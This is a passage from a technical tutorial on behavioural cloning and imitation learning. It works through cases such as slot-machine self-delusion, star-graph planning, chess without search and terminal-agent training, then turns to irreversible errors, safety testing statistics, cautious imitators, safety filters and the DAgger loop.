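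Finally, cloning can't pick out the best parts of different demonstrations. Suppose a delivery has two legs. One driver takes 10 minutes for the first leg and 30 for the second, while another takes 30 and 10. Joining the two fast legs would take 20 minutes, but training a clone on both drivers doesn't favour those legs, because the loss doesn't include time. If the clone copies each driver half the time on each leg, it averages 40 minutes, the same as the drivers. Always taking the most common action can remove occasional slips, but finding the 20-minute route requires information about outcomes, which a later section covers.

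### Hidden plans

The recordings may leave out some of what the expert knows, such as the destination at the fork where ALVINN wavered. Giving the learner a memory does not reliably solve this. From recordings in which the expert moves into the left lane before turning left, a clone with a memory learns to guess the destination from earlier lane changes. When the clone drives, it makes the same guess from its own lane changes, which it chose without knowing the destination. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls such errors *self-delusions*.

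In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. If the model has to choose a box itself without knowing where the prize is, it picks one at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

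A second example shows how this affects later decisions. There are five slot machines. The best one pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Let θ be the best machine, a the machine just played and o the outcome. A model that predicts the expert's behaviour as well as possible updates its belief about θ according to

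$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The middle factor is the evidence from the choice of machine. Including it is correct if the expert made the choice, but if the learner made it, the choice contains no information about θ and the factor must be removed.

Suppose the learner plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The best machine fails 25% of the time and the others 75%, so the loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But the learner also treats its own choice as an expert's choice, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Together, these effects double the odds, so every losing pull makes the learner more confident that the machine is the best.

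| Losing pulls of machine 3 in a row | Belief that it is best, own choices counted as evidence | Correct belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues simulated a learner that counted its own choices as evidence and one that did not, with three runs of 20 pulls for each. The first settled on a wrong machine in two of its runs. In its worst run, it played the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times in total. The second ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

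A larger network or more recordings won't correct this mistake, because even a perfect predictor of the expert makes it. More varied data could have helped the clone that braked when the dashboard lamp was on, but it wouldn't help here. The learner also can't practise on the recordings, because they don't show what would have happened if it had played machine 3 where the expert played machine 1. Another recording that begins with machine 3 probably comes from an expert who had a different best machine in mind.

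One remedy is to have an expert who knows the demonstrator's private information say what it would do after each of the learner's own actions. This resembles DAgger but has a different rationale, since DAgger adds little if the learner can already predict the expert perfectly, whereas here even a perfect predictor needs the expert's answers. Usually, it is easier to record the private information θ, such as the destination or the instruction the demonstrator was following, and give it to the learner as an input. The problem then disappears because the learner's own actions provide no further information about θ. The problem is also negligible if the observations reveal the plan almost completely. A tester can check for it by starting the clone on a wrong choice and watching whether it changes course when the results are bad.

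### A path-finding task that defeats plain cloning

Planning can be hard to learn even when the learner sees everything the expert saw. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task in which several arms lead out from a start node, and each arm is a chain of nodes with random labels. A model receives the links between nodes in shuffled order, the start node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from start to goal. Only the first step involves a choice. An easy way to find the path is to follow the links backwards from the goal and then reverse the result.

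Bachmann and Nagarajan cloned the recorded solutions by training language models to predict each next node from the problem and the correct nodes before it. They used 200,000 examples and trained until the models fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same size, the models chose the right arm no more often than chance, which is about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. The result was the same for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, for a larger pretrained transformer, and for Mamba, which has a different architecture. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports poor results for ordinary next-token training on four more graph sizes.

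The failure comes from a shortcut the model learns during training. Because it sees the correct previous node, it can predict every node except the first by looking up one link. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to find the route. It has to learn the whole backward search from predicting the first node alone, and in their analysis a search with one wrong step is no better than a guess. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model would have to find the one correct combination among 100,000.

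Forcing the models to start down a random arm confirmed this. In nearly all cases they followed it to its end, even though the goal was elsewhere. Such a model would still score well on held-out accuracy. With two arms of four nodes each, it predicts the first node correctly half the time and the other three every time, so it gets 87.5% of nodes right but only 50% of paths. These failures don't come from compounding errors, because the mistake occurs at the first step, in a state that the recordings cover well.

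Reversing the recorded path solved the problem, even for models trained from scratch. The model then writes the goal first and finds each later node with a simple lookup. Hiding all earlier nodes during training also worked on some easier graphs, but in most cases models trained this way could not fit even the training data.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that more complex tasks, such as writing stories, would suffer from the same failure. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes this. He confirmed that small transformers fail the original task even on graphs with nine nodes, but found several minor changes that made it learnable with next-token training. They included hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes, mixing graphs of different sizes, and letting the goal be any node on the arm instead of always the last. The third change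 leaves the shortcut fully available. Frydenlund concludes that the shortcut isn't what makes the task hard. He thinks the models lack easier versions of the problem, such as a goal two links away, from which to learn the search one step at a time.

Frydenlund also trained models to list the first and last node of every arm before answering, which requires tracing the arms but not choosing between them. They learned to solve the task in only 4 of 80 trials, which he takes as evidence that the difficulty lies in tracing an arm rather than in planning. For someone deciding whether to clone, this distinction mainly affects how far the result applies. Ordinary data usually contain problems of many sizes, so a failure that depends on every problem having the same size is weak evidence about cloning on such data. But none of Frydenlund's fixes scaled well to more or longer arms.

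Another remedy is to train the model to predict more than one step ahead. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on two-armed graphs to predict several upcoming nodes at once, though the models still produced one node at a time when tested. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. Training to predict two nodes at once raised it to 100% with half a million examples. Huang and colleagues show that the extra prediction trains the network's first layer to attend to the goal, so the next layer only has to find the node that leads there.

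The gain extended to other tasks. On 3-SAT, a logic problem in which the model must find values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% with seven predicted tokens. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. For robots, predicting several actions but executing only the first did not protect against growing errors. Predicting several tokens helps here because the extra predictions change what the network learns, and it requires no data beyond the original recordings.

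### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared copying a chess planner's moves with learning its evaluations. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, to evaluate positions from human games, and trained three small networks on positions from a million games. The first cloned the move Stockfish rated best. The second estimated the chance of winning from a position, and the third estimated it for each legal move. The second and third play the move with the best estimate, and none of the three searches through sequences of moves.

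| What the network predicts | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Puzzles solved | Relative rating, equal number of training examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best move (cloning) | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 |
| The value of a position | 58.5% | 77.5% | +264 |
| The value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | +252 |

The clone agreed with Stockfish almost as often as the network that valued positions did, but it solved far fewer puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right, and puzzles usually have one move that is much better than the rest. Knowing how much each move matters is likely to help most in such positions.

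The third network has an advantage in the first two columns because it had about 30 times as many training examples as the others, one for every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million examples for each network. Valuing moves was then no better than valuing positions, but both still beat the clone by about 250 rating points, which means scoring roughly 81% of the points in a match.

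Ruoss and colleagues think the clone did worse because its data contained less information: Stockfish had scored all the moves, but the cloning data kept only the best one. They suspect that training the clone on probabilities for all the moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. If the expert is a program, saving its scores for the rejected actions is therefore an easy precaution. This is harder with human experts, but they can sometimes say which alternatives they considered and how bad those were.

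A learner can play well without search even when the expert it copies plans ahead. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to estimate the value of chess moves had 270 million parameters and used 10 million games. It solved 95.4% of puzzles and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans. Memorisation can't explain the puzzle score, since only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Even a small network trained by behavioural cloning solved about two thirds of the puzzles it was given. With enough examples, supervised learning can compress much of a search into a direct response to the position.

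### Copying the steps of the search

If the expert's search is itself available, a learner can imitate that too. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, tested this on mazes. Their expert used breadth-first search, which explores outward from the start one step at a time until it finds the goal, then traces the route back. They saved a picture of the explored area after every expansion. The learner had to predict each picture from the one before and finally the action:

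$$p(a,x\mid s)=p(a\mid x_L)\,\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}p(x_\ell\mid x_{\ell-1})\;p(x_0\mid s).$$

Here s is the maze, x₀ to x_L are the pictures and a is the action. Ordinary cloning keeps only s and a. The new factors replace one difficult prediction with many easy ones, each of which only has to extend the explored area by one square.

The networks trained on between 5 and 40 mazes and were then tested on new ones. In new mazes of 32 by 32 squares, plain cloning never reached the goal, although it succeeded almost every time in the mazes it had trained on. Copying the search generalised well, with up to 100% success on new mazes. A third network trained on the same search data but predicted the pictures as a side task, separately from the action. It did better than plain cloning in small mazes but not in large ones. The learner therefore had to carry out the search before acting, not just see it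 during training.

Copying the expert's full search isn't always practical. For a set of miniature video games, Yang and colleagues recorded only the final plan and trained the learner to predict the goal first, then the actions backwards from it. This is the same reversal that made the star graph easy. The learner outperformed the other clones in all the games, including versions with random disturbances in which the original search did poorly. In a task where two simulated robot arms swept particles into bowls, predicting the next target position before the movement got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method.

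*Thought Cloning* (2023) extends the idea to demonstrators who think out loud, training a learner to imitate both their thoughts and their actions. In BabyAI, a simulated world where an agent follows written instructions, this worked better than cloning actions alone, even when the action-only learner had the capacity to form its own internal thoughts. The thoughts in this experiment were synthetic, so they matched the actions by design. A person's explanation may leave out the reason that decided their action, and a learner trained on such explanations would then learn to produce plausible reasons followed by actions that those reasons poorly support.

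Copying a search also has drawbacks. The learner has to generate all the intermediate steps before each action, which may be too slow for a controller that acts 25 times a second. Someone has to choose which steps to record and in what form, and Yang and colleagues expect this to take some trial and error in each new domain.

### Long recordings of language-model agents

A language model working in a computer terminal leaves a more complete record of its problem solving than a chess player does. It runs a command, reads the error message, changes a file and tries again, so the recording includes much of its search. Developers often train a small agent by behavioural cloning on such recordings from a stronger one.

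Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, studied how much of each recording to use for training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on recordings of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 successfully completing tasks. They cut the recordings off after 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and gave each resulting agent eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computing tasks.

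| Tokens kept per recording | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes after recovering from an error | Training time (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 61 | 10 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 72 | 22 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 82 | 35 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 83 | 51 |

Most of the gain from lengthening extracts to 12,000 tokens came from attempts in which the agent hit a failure and recovered. Agents trained on short extracts tended to stop too early, which makes sense because the teacher diagnoses and repairs its mistakes in the later parts of a long recording. Beyond 12,000 tokens, the number of successes stopped rising, and the average length of a successful attempt rose from 10.8 steps to 12.7. Dang and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. Longer extracts show more of the behaviour the agent will need, but situations late in a task vary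 so much that an agent learns little about each from a limited number of recordings.

Choosing among the recordings helped more than adding length. Dang and colleagues first trained an agent on short extracts, then continued training on only the later parts to which this agent already assigned the highest probability. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successes from 110 to 126. Using half of the long recordings still gave 122 successes and cut training time by 23%. The method also produced gains of 14% and 13% on two other sets of tasks.

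These experiments cover one small model and one teacher, so the best length will vary. They still show that cloning can teach an agent to carry out long tasks with many dependent steps, provided the recordings include the attempts and corrections. Selecting the most probable continuations may discard the unusual plans that the agent most needs to learn.

### When a copied plan is enough

Imitating a planner is reasonable if the learner can see the goal and any private information the plan depended on, and if new problems resemble the recorded ones. The data should also include the intermediate steps, in an order where each follows easily from those before it. The chess results show that a large enough set of examples can partly make up for missing steps.

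Similarity to the training data matters even for a network that seems to have learned general principles. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the value of chess moves, then tested it on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions but keeps almost all the rules. Its rating against other programs fell from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539.

A policy that chooses each action without remembering its earlier choices may also fail to finish a plan. In winning positions, the chess networks often rated several moves at nearly 100%. One might begin a checkmate in three moves and another a checkmate in five, and a network could keep switching between them. Games that it should have won sometimes ended in a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by using Stockfish to choose the move when the top five all looked winning. In a task without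 such an engine, the learner needs some record of the plan it has started.

The learner's main limitation is that it can't check a plan before acting on it. A network that has copied search steps can wrongly predict that a route is clear, and nothing in its training data for that route will correct the error. Searching with a real model of the environment can correct it. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, was rated 2,292 when it used only its network's suggested moves and 2,858 when it searched 400 simulated continuations per move, a gain of 566 points. By comparison, enlarging the networks of Ruoss and colleagues from 9 to 270 million parameters raised their rating by 274 points, to 2,299.

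The 2018 slide advised against cloning for long-term objectives "without a stronger model". That phrase could mean a larger network or a model that lets the player test its moves in advance. Both helped in chess, but the second helped about twice as much. A project with an accurate simulator and enough time per decision can use the clone to suggest actions and a search to choose among them.

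## Tasks where one mistake cannot be undone

A chess program can use search to reject a losing move before playing it, but many tasks offer no way to test an action first. In some of these tasks, a single wrong action ruins the whole run, such as when a robot drops a glass or a software agent deletes the only copy of a file. Whether behavioural cloning is acceptable in these tasks depends on how much damage one wrong action can do and how many decisions carry that risk.

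### Recoverability and critical states

An earlier bound contained a number u, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the same quantity in terms of reward and call it μ, the *recoverability*:

$$\mu=\max_{s,a,t}\Big[Q_t^{\pi^*}\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big)-Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a)\Big]_+$$

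Here Q is the total reward expected from step t onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert makes all later decisions. The difference is how much expected reward is lost by taking action a instead of the expert's choice, and the plus sign turns negative values into 0. Despite its name, a high μ means mistakes are hard to recover from.

An engineer can estimate μ in a simulator by starting from recorded states, forcing a wrong action, letting the expert take over and comparing the total reward with that of an undisturbed run. The largest loss found is only a lower bound on μ, since the search may miss the worst state.

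The definition also assumes that only one action is wrong. At 25 decisions a second, one steering command lasts 40 milliseconds, and an expert could correct almost any single bad command. A clone's mistakes usually last longer, and if a safety driver needs a second to react, the car executes 25 wrong commands first. A more realistic test forces the wrong action for as long as a real takeover would take, or for a whole chunk if the policy executes its actions in chunks.

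Because μ is the worst case over all states, it doesn't show how many states are dangerous. Kumar and colleagues describe this with *critical states*. They call a state s non-critical if a large set of actions a satisfies

$$\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a')-Q^*(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{c}{T},$$

where Q\* assumes the best possible decisions from then on and c is a small tolerance. A policy that always chose from this set would lose at most c over the whole run. In a critical state, only a few actions are this good and the others cost much more.

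Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for each of 1,000 steps and earns nothing after a wreck. The cloned policy that controls it has a 0.0001 chance of taking a wrong action at every step. In a wide corridor, the robot loses at most 2 points after a wrong turn before it is back on course. A second route has a narrow doorway halfway along, next to a staircase, and a wrong action there tips the robot down the stairs. A third route follows a cliff edge all the way.

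| | Wide corridor | Narrow doorway | Cliff edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical steps | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| μ (points) | 2 | about 500 | 1,000 |
| Runs that end in a wreck | 0% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Average loss (points) | at most 0.2 | about 0.5 | 48 |

The doorway's μ is half the cliff's, but its average loss is about a hundred times smaller (ignoring the small cost of wrong turns elsewhere on the route). A large μ alone therefore does not rule out cloning. If the critical steps are few and easy to recognise, a team can clone the rest of the task and use a scripted controller for the doorway. Grasping is similar. Kumar and colleagues point out that a robot arm can approach an object in many ways and still pick it up, but has to be careful once it is holding something that could break.

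A learner may be able to recover from a state that is missing from the demonstrations. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) illustrates this with two small tasks. LOOP works like the earlier junction example, in which one wrong turn leaves the learner making mistakes in an unfamiliar state until the end. The expert could return with one correct action, so μ is 1. In CLIFF, a mistake leads to a state with no exit, and μ is about T. A clone can do equally badly in both tasks, but extra demonstrations from the state reached after a mistake would fix the problem in LOOP and be useless in CLIFF.

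### Why a good average can hide fatal errors

If each step carries an independent probability p of a fatal error, the chance that a run of T steps contains one is

$$1-(1-p)^T\;\approx\;1-e^{-pT}.$$

If a policy has a 0.0001 chance of making a fatal error at each step, about 63% of 10,000-step runs will end in one. Keeping that share below 1% requires a per-step chance of about one in a million. At 25 decisions a second, 10,000 steps take less than seven minutes.

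As with chess moves, the training loss counts fatal and harmless errors alike. Suppose clone A disagrees with the expert at 2% of steps, always harmlessly. Clone B disagrees at only 0.5% of steps, but one in 50 of its disagreements is fatal. B has a quarter of A's error rate, yet it makes a fatal error in 63% of 10,000-step runs. In a test on 100,000 held-out steps, B would make about 500 errors, and someone would have to work out the consequences of each to find the ten or so fatal ones. If B made a fatal error only once in a million steps, a test of this size would usually contain none.

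The formula assumes the same risk at every step. If fatal errors happen only in fog, and one run in 100 takes place in fog, at most 1% of runs can fail, however often the clone errs in those runs. Evaluators should therefore report the risk per run as well as per step, and multiply the risk per run by the number of runs they plan. A robot with a 1% risk per run that makes ten runs a day will last about ten days on average.

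### How many clean runs a safety claim needs

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or 5,000 hours of testing at ten minutes per run. If one run fails, it takes about 47,000 runs in total.

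A clone that only just meets the target would pass this test 5% of the time, and one ten times safer than the target would pass about 74% of the time. A team planning such a test therefore needs a clone much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing.

The runs also have to come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Repeating one starting position 30,000 times or testing in a single week's weather provides much less evidence. If the team retrains the clone or replaces its camera, it has to start the count again unless it can show that the change doesn't affect safety.

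Measuring the rate of rare accidents takes an impractical amount of test driving. Americans die on the road at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and showing that self-driving cars match this rate takes 275 million miles without a fatal accident, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. *Driving to Safety*, the study by Kalra and Paddock behind this figure, estimated that existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, and concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence.

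A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that this calculation ignores everything except the miles driven. Engineers take many precautions before they build a car, so it is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose they are 90% sure that the failure rate is one in a million runs, and otherwise expect one in 1,000. After 3,000 clean runs, the probability of the worse rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The rule of three alone would only put the rate below 1 in 1,000. But the 0.6% figure depends heavily on the initial 90%, which needs its own evidence. The post also warns that people still claim high levels of safety on far too little evidence.

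Knowing the critical states can shorten the test. If the doorway is the only dangerous part of the route, the team can test just the doorway. At ten seconds per passage, 30,000 passages take about 83 hours. The robot has to start each passage from the positions and angles at which the clone arrives at the door, because the expert may approach it differently.

### Why asking the expert afterwards is not enough

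The usual remedy for compounding errors is DAgger, which questions the expert about states the learner has reached. For a deterministic expert and n training runs, Foster and colleagues give the bound

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\mu\,T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

DAgger's bound depends on μ, the most reward that one error can lose if the expert acts from then on. The classical bound for cloning is the same but replaces μ with R, the range of total rewards. If one error can ruin the whole run, μ equals R and the two bounds are equal. The newer bound for cloning with logarithmic loss, R log|Π|/n, is then smaller than both by a factor of T, the number of steps in a run. Because these are upper bounds, they don't show that DAgger will do worse than cloning, only that its theoretical advantage depends on being able to correct mistakes with little loss of reward.

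*Of Moments and Matching* also gives a lower bound for tasks like CLIFF. A learner with error rate κ in a single state can lose reward in proportion to κT², where T is the length of the task, even if the expert answers questions about every state. To keep the loss from growing faster than T, the learner has to make errors less often as the task gets longer.

Collecting the data is dangerous too. If an early clone has a 1% chance of a fatal error per run, 1,000 training runs will wreck about ten robots. The states after a wreck are useless for training, since no action there helps. The useful states are those just before a fatal error, where the right action can still prevent it. Reaching them safely requires a simulator or a supervisor who can intervene in time.

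### Asking before acting

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that requests help before it acts. The paper considers one long run with no restarts, in which a mistake can change everything that follows. For example, a sales representative who emails potential clients cannot restart a relationship with a client after a mistake.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator. Each model π has an initial weight w(π) and assigns a probability to every action after any history h. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave that action. It does not update the weights after its own actions, so it avoids the self-delusions that Ortega and colleagues described.

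The imitator then ranks the models by weight and keeps only the plausible ones. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen by the designer. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives:

$$\pi_i(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi\ \text{plausible}}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid h).$$

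When the models' predictions differ, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability θ, the imitator lets the demonstrator decide.

Suppose a car meets an obstacle and two models are plausible, with equal weight.

| | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | |
| Model 2 | 70% | 0% | 30% | |
| Average of the two | 80% | 5% | 15% | |
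| Cautious imitator | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

If model 1 is correct, the demonstrator never swerves right, perhaps because there is a drop on that side. A clone that averaged the models would swerve right 15% of the time, while the cautious imitator never would.

As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. If we include the decisions it hands over, an action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be under the demonstrator. The two can therefore drift apart only while the imitator is still asking questions. Cohen and colleagues proved that

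$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{3}\Big]\;\le\; s,\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w^*}+12\Big),$$

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w\* is the initial weight of the true demonstrator. The sum stays finite however long the run lasts, so questions must become rarer. The bound implies at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3) questions in t steps on average. If a run is 1,000 times as long, this limit on the share of steps with a question is ten times lower.

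Their main safety result covers any event, such as a crash, whether or not the designer thought of it. If the event has an extremely small probability P within t steps when the demonstrator acts throughout, its probability under the imitator is at most roughly

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\big(\ln (1/P)\big)^3}.$$

This goes to 0 as P does, though very slowly. The result excludes cases where the true demonstrator drops out of the plausible set, which happen with probability at most α/w\*. It holds however bad the event is, whereas the bounds for DAgger and ordinary cloning assume that the total loss is limited.

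Cohen and colleagues illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the agent specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The agent includes each feature with a probability that depends on the client, and a client who notices that the choices don't fit these probabilities leaves for good. The imitator considered about 530,000 models of the agent. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent roughly 487 questions per simulation, and no client left. About three in eight steps contained a request, so the imitator asked questions on about 4% of the recommendations.

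The theorem guarantees far less than this. In the example, α is 10⁻¹⁴, which makes s about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the limit on questions is far higher than the number of steps. The limit on unlikely events is below 1 only if P is smaller than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹), so in practice the guarantee covers only events that the demonstrator would never cause. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

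The proof also needs several assumptions. The list of models must contain the true demonstrator, which the paper acknowledges is often unrealistic. The designer must set α well below w\*, which is usually unknown, and the paper gives no general advice on estimating it. The result about unlikely events also requires that the demonstrator and the environment respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A client who is ruder to machines than to people would violate this condition. Finally, a demonstrator must be available at every step, which is feasible for emails but not for a car that needs an answer within 40 milliseconds.

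A neural network can't keep track of every possible demonstrator. In practice, one can instead train several networks and ask the expert when the networks disagree, which Cohen and colleagues note has worked well in experiments. However, the theorem doesn't cover this substitute because none of the networks is likely to match the demonstrator exactly. Mistakes that all the networks share would still go unnoticed. The method also copies the risks the demonstrator takes, so whether human behaviour is safe enough to copy is a separate question.

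### Fallback controllers and action filters

When nobody can answer in time, a separate program can check each action before the machine executes it. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check for robot arms that work near people. Before each small movement, the program calculates everywhere the person could be in the next moments, given a maximum speed. It also calculates where the arm would be if it made the movement and then braked to a stop along its planned path. If these regions don't overlap, the arm moves. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last successful check. The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop, provided the sensors and the limits on human movement are accurate.

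The filter was tested on policies cloned from 50 demonstrations per task. The robot arm had to sort blocks next to a person, take a block from a moving hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Without the filter, the policies completed 79% of tasks on average, but every run broke the safety rules at some point. With it, they completed 80% and broke no rules. The rules are strict, so breaking one doesn't mean someone would have been hurt. In the sorting task, for example, the arm breaks them if it is moving at all when a collision is possible. For the tasks that allow contact, the rules limit the energy of an impact.

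Another kind of filter steers the robot around a danger. It uses a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast the robot can approach an obstacle. If h is the distance to the obstacle, a simple version requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\;\ge\;-k\,h .$$

With k = 2 per second, a gripper 10 cm away can approach at up to 20 cm per second, and one that is 1 cm away at up to 2 cm per second. If the policy's action is too fast, the filter substitutes the closest action within the limit. In the sorting task, policies with this filter succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for the braking filter. The speed-limiting filter often pushed the arm off its usual path into states that the demonstrations didn't cover, and the clone couldn't return to that path.

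Braking works when the danger moves away, but not when a box permanently blocks the path. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Intervention-Robust VLA* with two pretrained robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. They trained each on 200 demonstrations per task and counted how many of 20 runs in each setting finished the task without a collision.

| Safe success | π0.5, sponge into basket | π0.5, close drawer | GR00T, sponge into basket | GR00T, close drawer |
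| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, usual demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter, usual demonstrations | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter, varied paths | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, detours around obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Every run without the filter included a collision. The filter prevented collisions but usually left the robot unable to finish. The robot succeeded more often when three quarters of the demonstrations took different routes to the goal, even if those demonstrations contained no obstacles. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the improvement came from their variety. A filter itself causes covariate shift, so the demonstrations have to cover the states it pushes the robot into.

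The filter was still necessary with varied demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues turned it off for π0.5 on the sponge task, only 80% of runs were collision-free after training on varied paths, and 65% after training on detours. With obstacles different from those in training, the figures fell to 50% and 35%.

The 240 filtered runs in the table had no collisions, but by the rule of three this shows only that the collision rate is below about 1.25% under these conditions. Any stronger claim depends on the filter's mathematics and assumptions. A vision model has to find the obstacle in the camera image, and the safety rule covers only the robot's hand, not the rest of the arm. If poor lighting can mislead both the clone and the filter, their errors aren't independent, and multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often both fail together.

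Stopping isn't always safe, so it also needs testing. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a robot that freezes while pouring hot water keeps pouring. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes how to train a policy to hold its arm still when the original task is prohibited. Before training, the method checks that a simple scripted hold is safe in the states where the hold may have to take over. The learned version can still make mistakes, so a scripted stop is the better last resort where one exists.

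Some rules, such as "do not carry liquid over the laptop", are hard to express as distances. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests a learned filter that takes the rule in words, estimates whether the next action would break it and, if so, switches to a policy trained for safety. The filter is more flexible than a geometric rule, but it is also a learned model, so it needs the same kind of testing as the clone.

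### Human approval

Human approval works best for tasks with few irreversible steps and enough time to review them. Suppose a software agent takes 10,000 steps, five of which delete data or send money, and it has a 1% chance of making a serious error on each of those five. About 4.9% of runs would cause lasting damage. A reviewer who catches nine errors out of ten would reduce this to about 0.5%. If the agent asks for approval hundreds of times a day, the reviewer will probably start approving requests without reading them, so the list of steps that need approval should be short.

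Making the step reversible is often better. If deleted files go to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, someone can restore a wrongly deleted file in a few minutes. A payment system can hold transfers for an hour before sending them. Both changes reduce μ, so they help even when neither the clone nor the reviewer notices the error immediately.

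## Asking the expert again

A reviewer who blocks a bad action protects only that run, unless the correction also goes into the training data, where it can improve every later run. In *interactive imitation*, the learner acts and the expert says what it should have done in the states it reached. Behavioural cloning lacks this feedback, but collecting it takes up the expert's time, and the answers are not always good.

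### The DAgger loop

The standard method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the paper that set out the two objectives.

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy by cloning.
2. Let the policy do the task and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs of states and actions to all the earlier ones.
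5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the team keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

The learner normally chooses every action during a run, so the expert's answers do not affect the run that produced the states. In an optional variant, the expert chooses each action with probability β, which starts at 1 and shrinks each round. This keeps the first rounds useful, because early policies are poor and can fill the data with states that no later policy will visit.

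### Why the loop settles down

Each new policy reaches new states, so its training data always come from earlier policies. The proof that this does no lasting harm comes from *online learning*, the theory of making repeated choices when the loss can change after every choice. Let πᵢ be the policy that acts in round i, and let

$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

be the loss of any policy π on the states that πᵢ reached. The learner has to choose πᵢ before it knows this loss. An online learning method is *no-regret* if

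$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N ,$$

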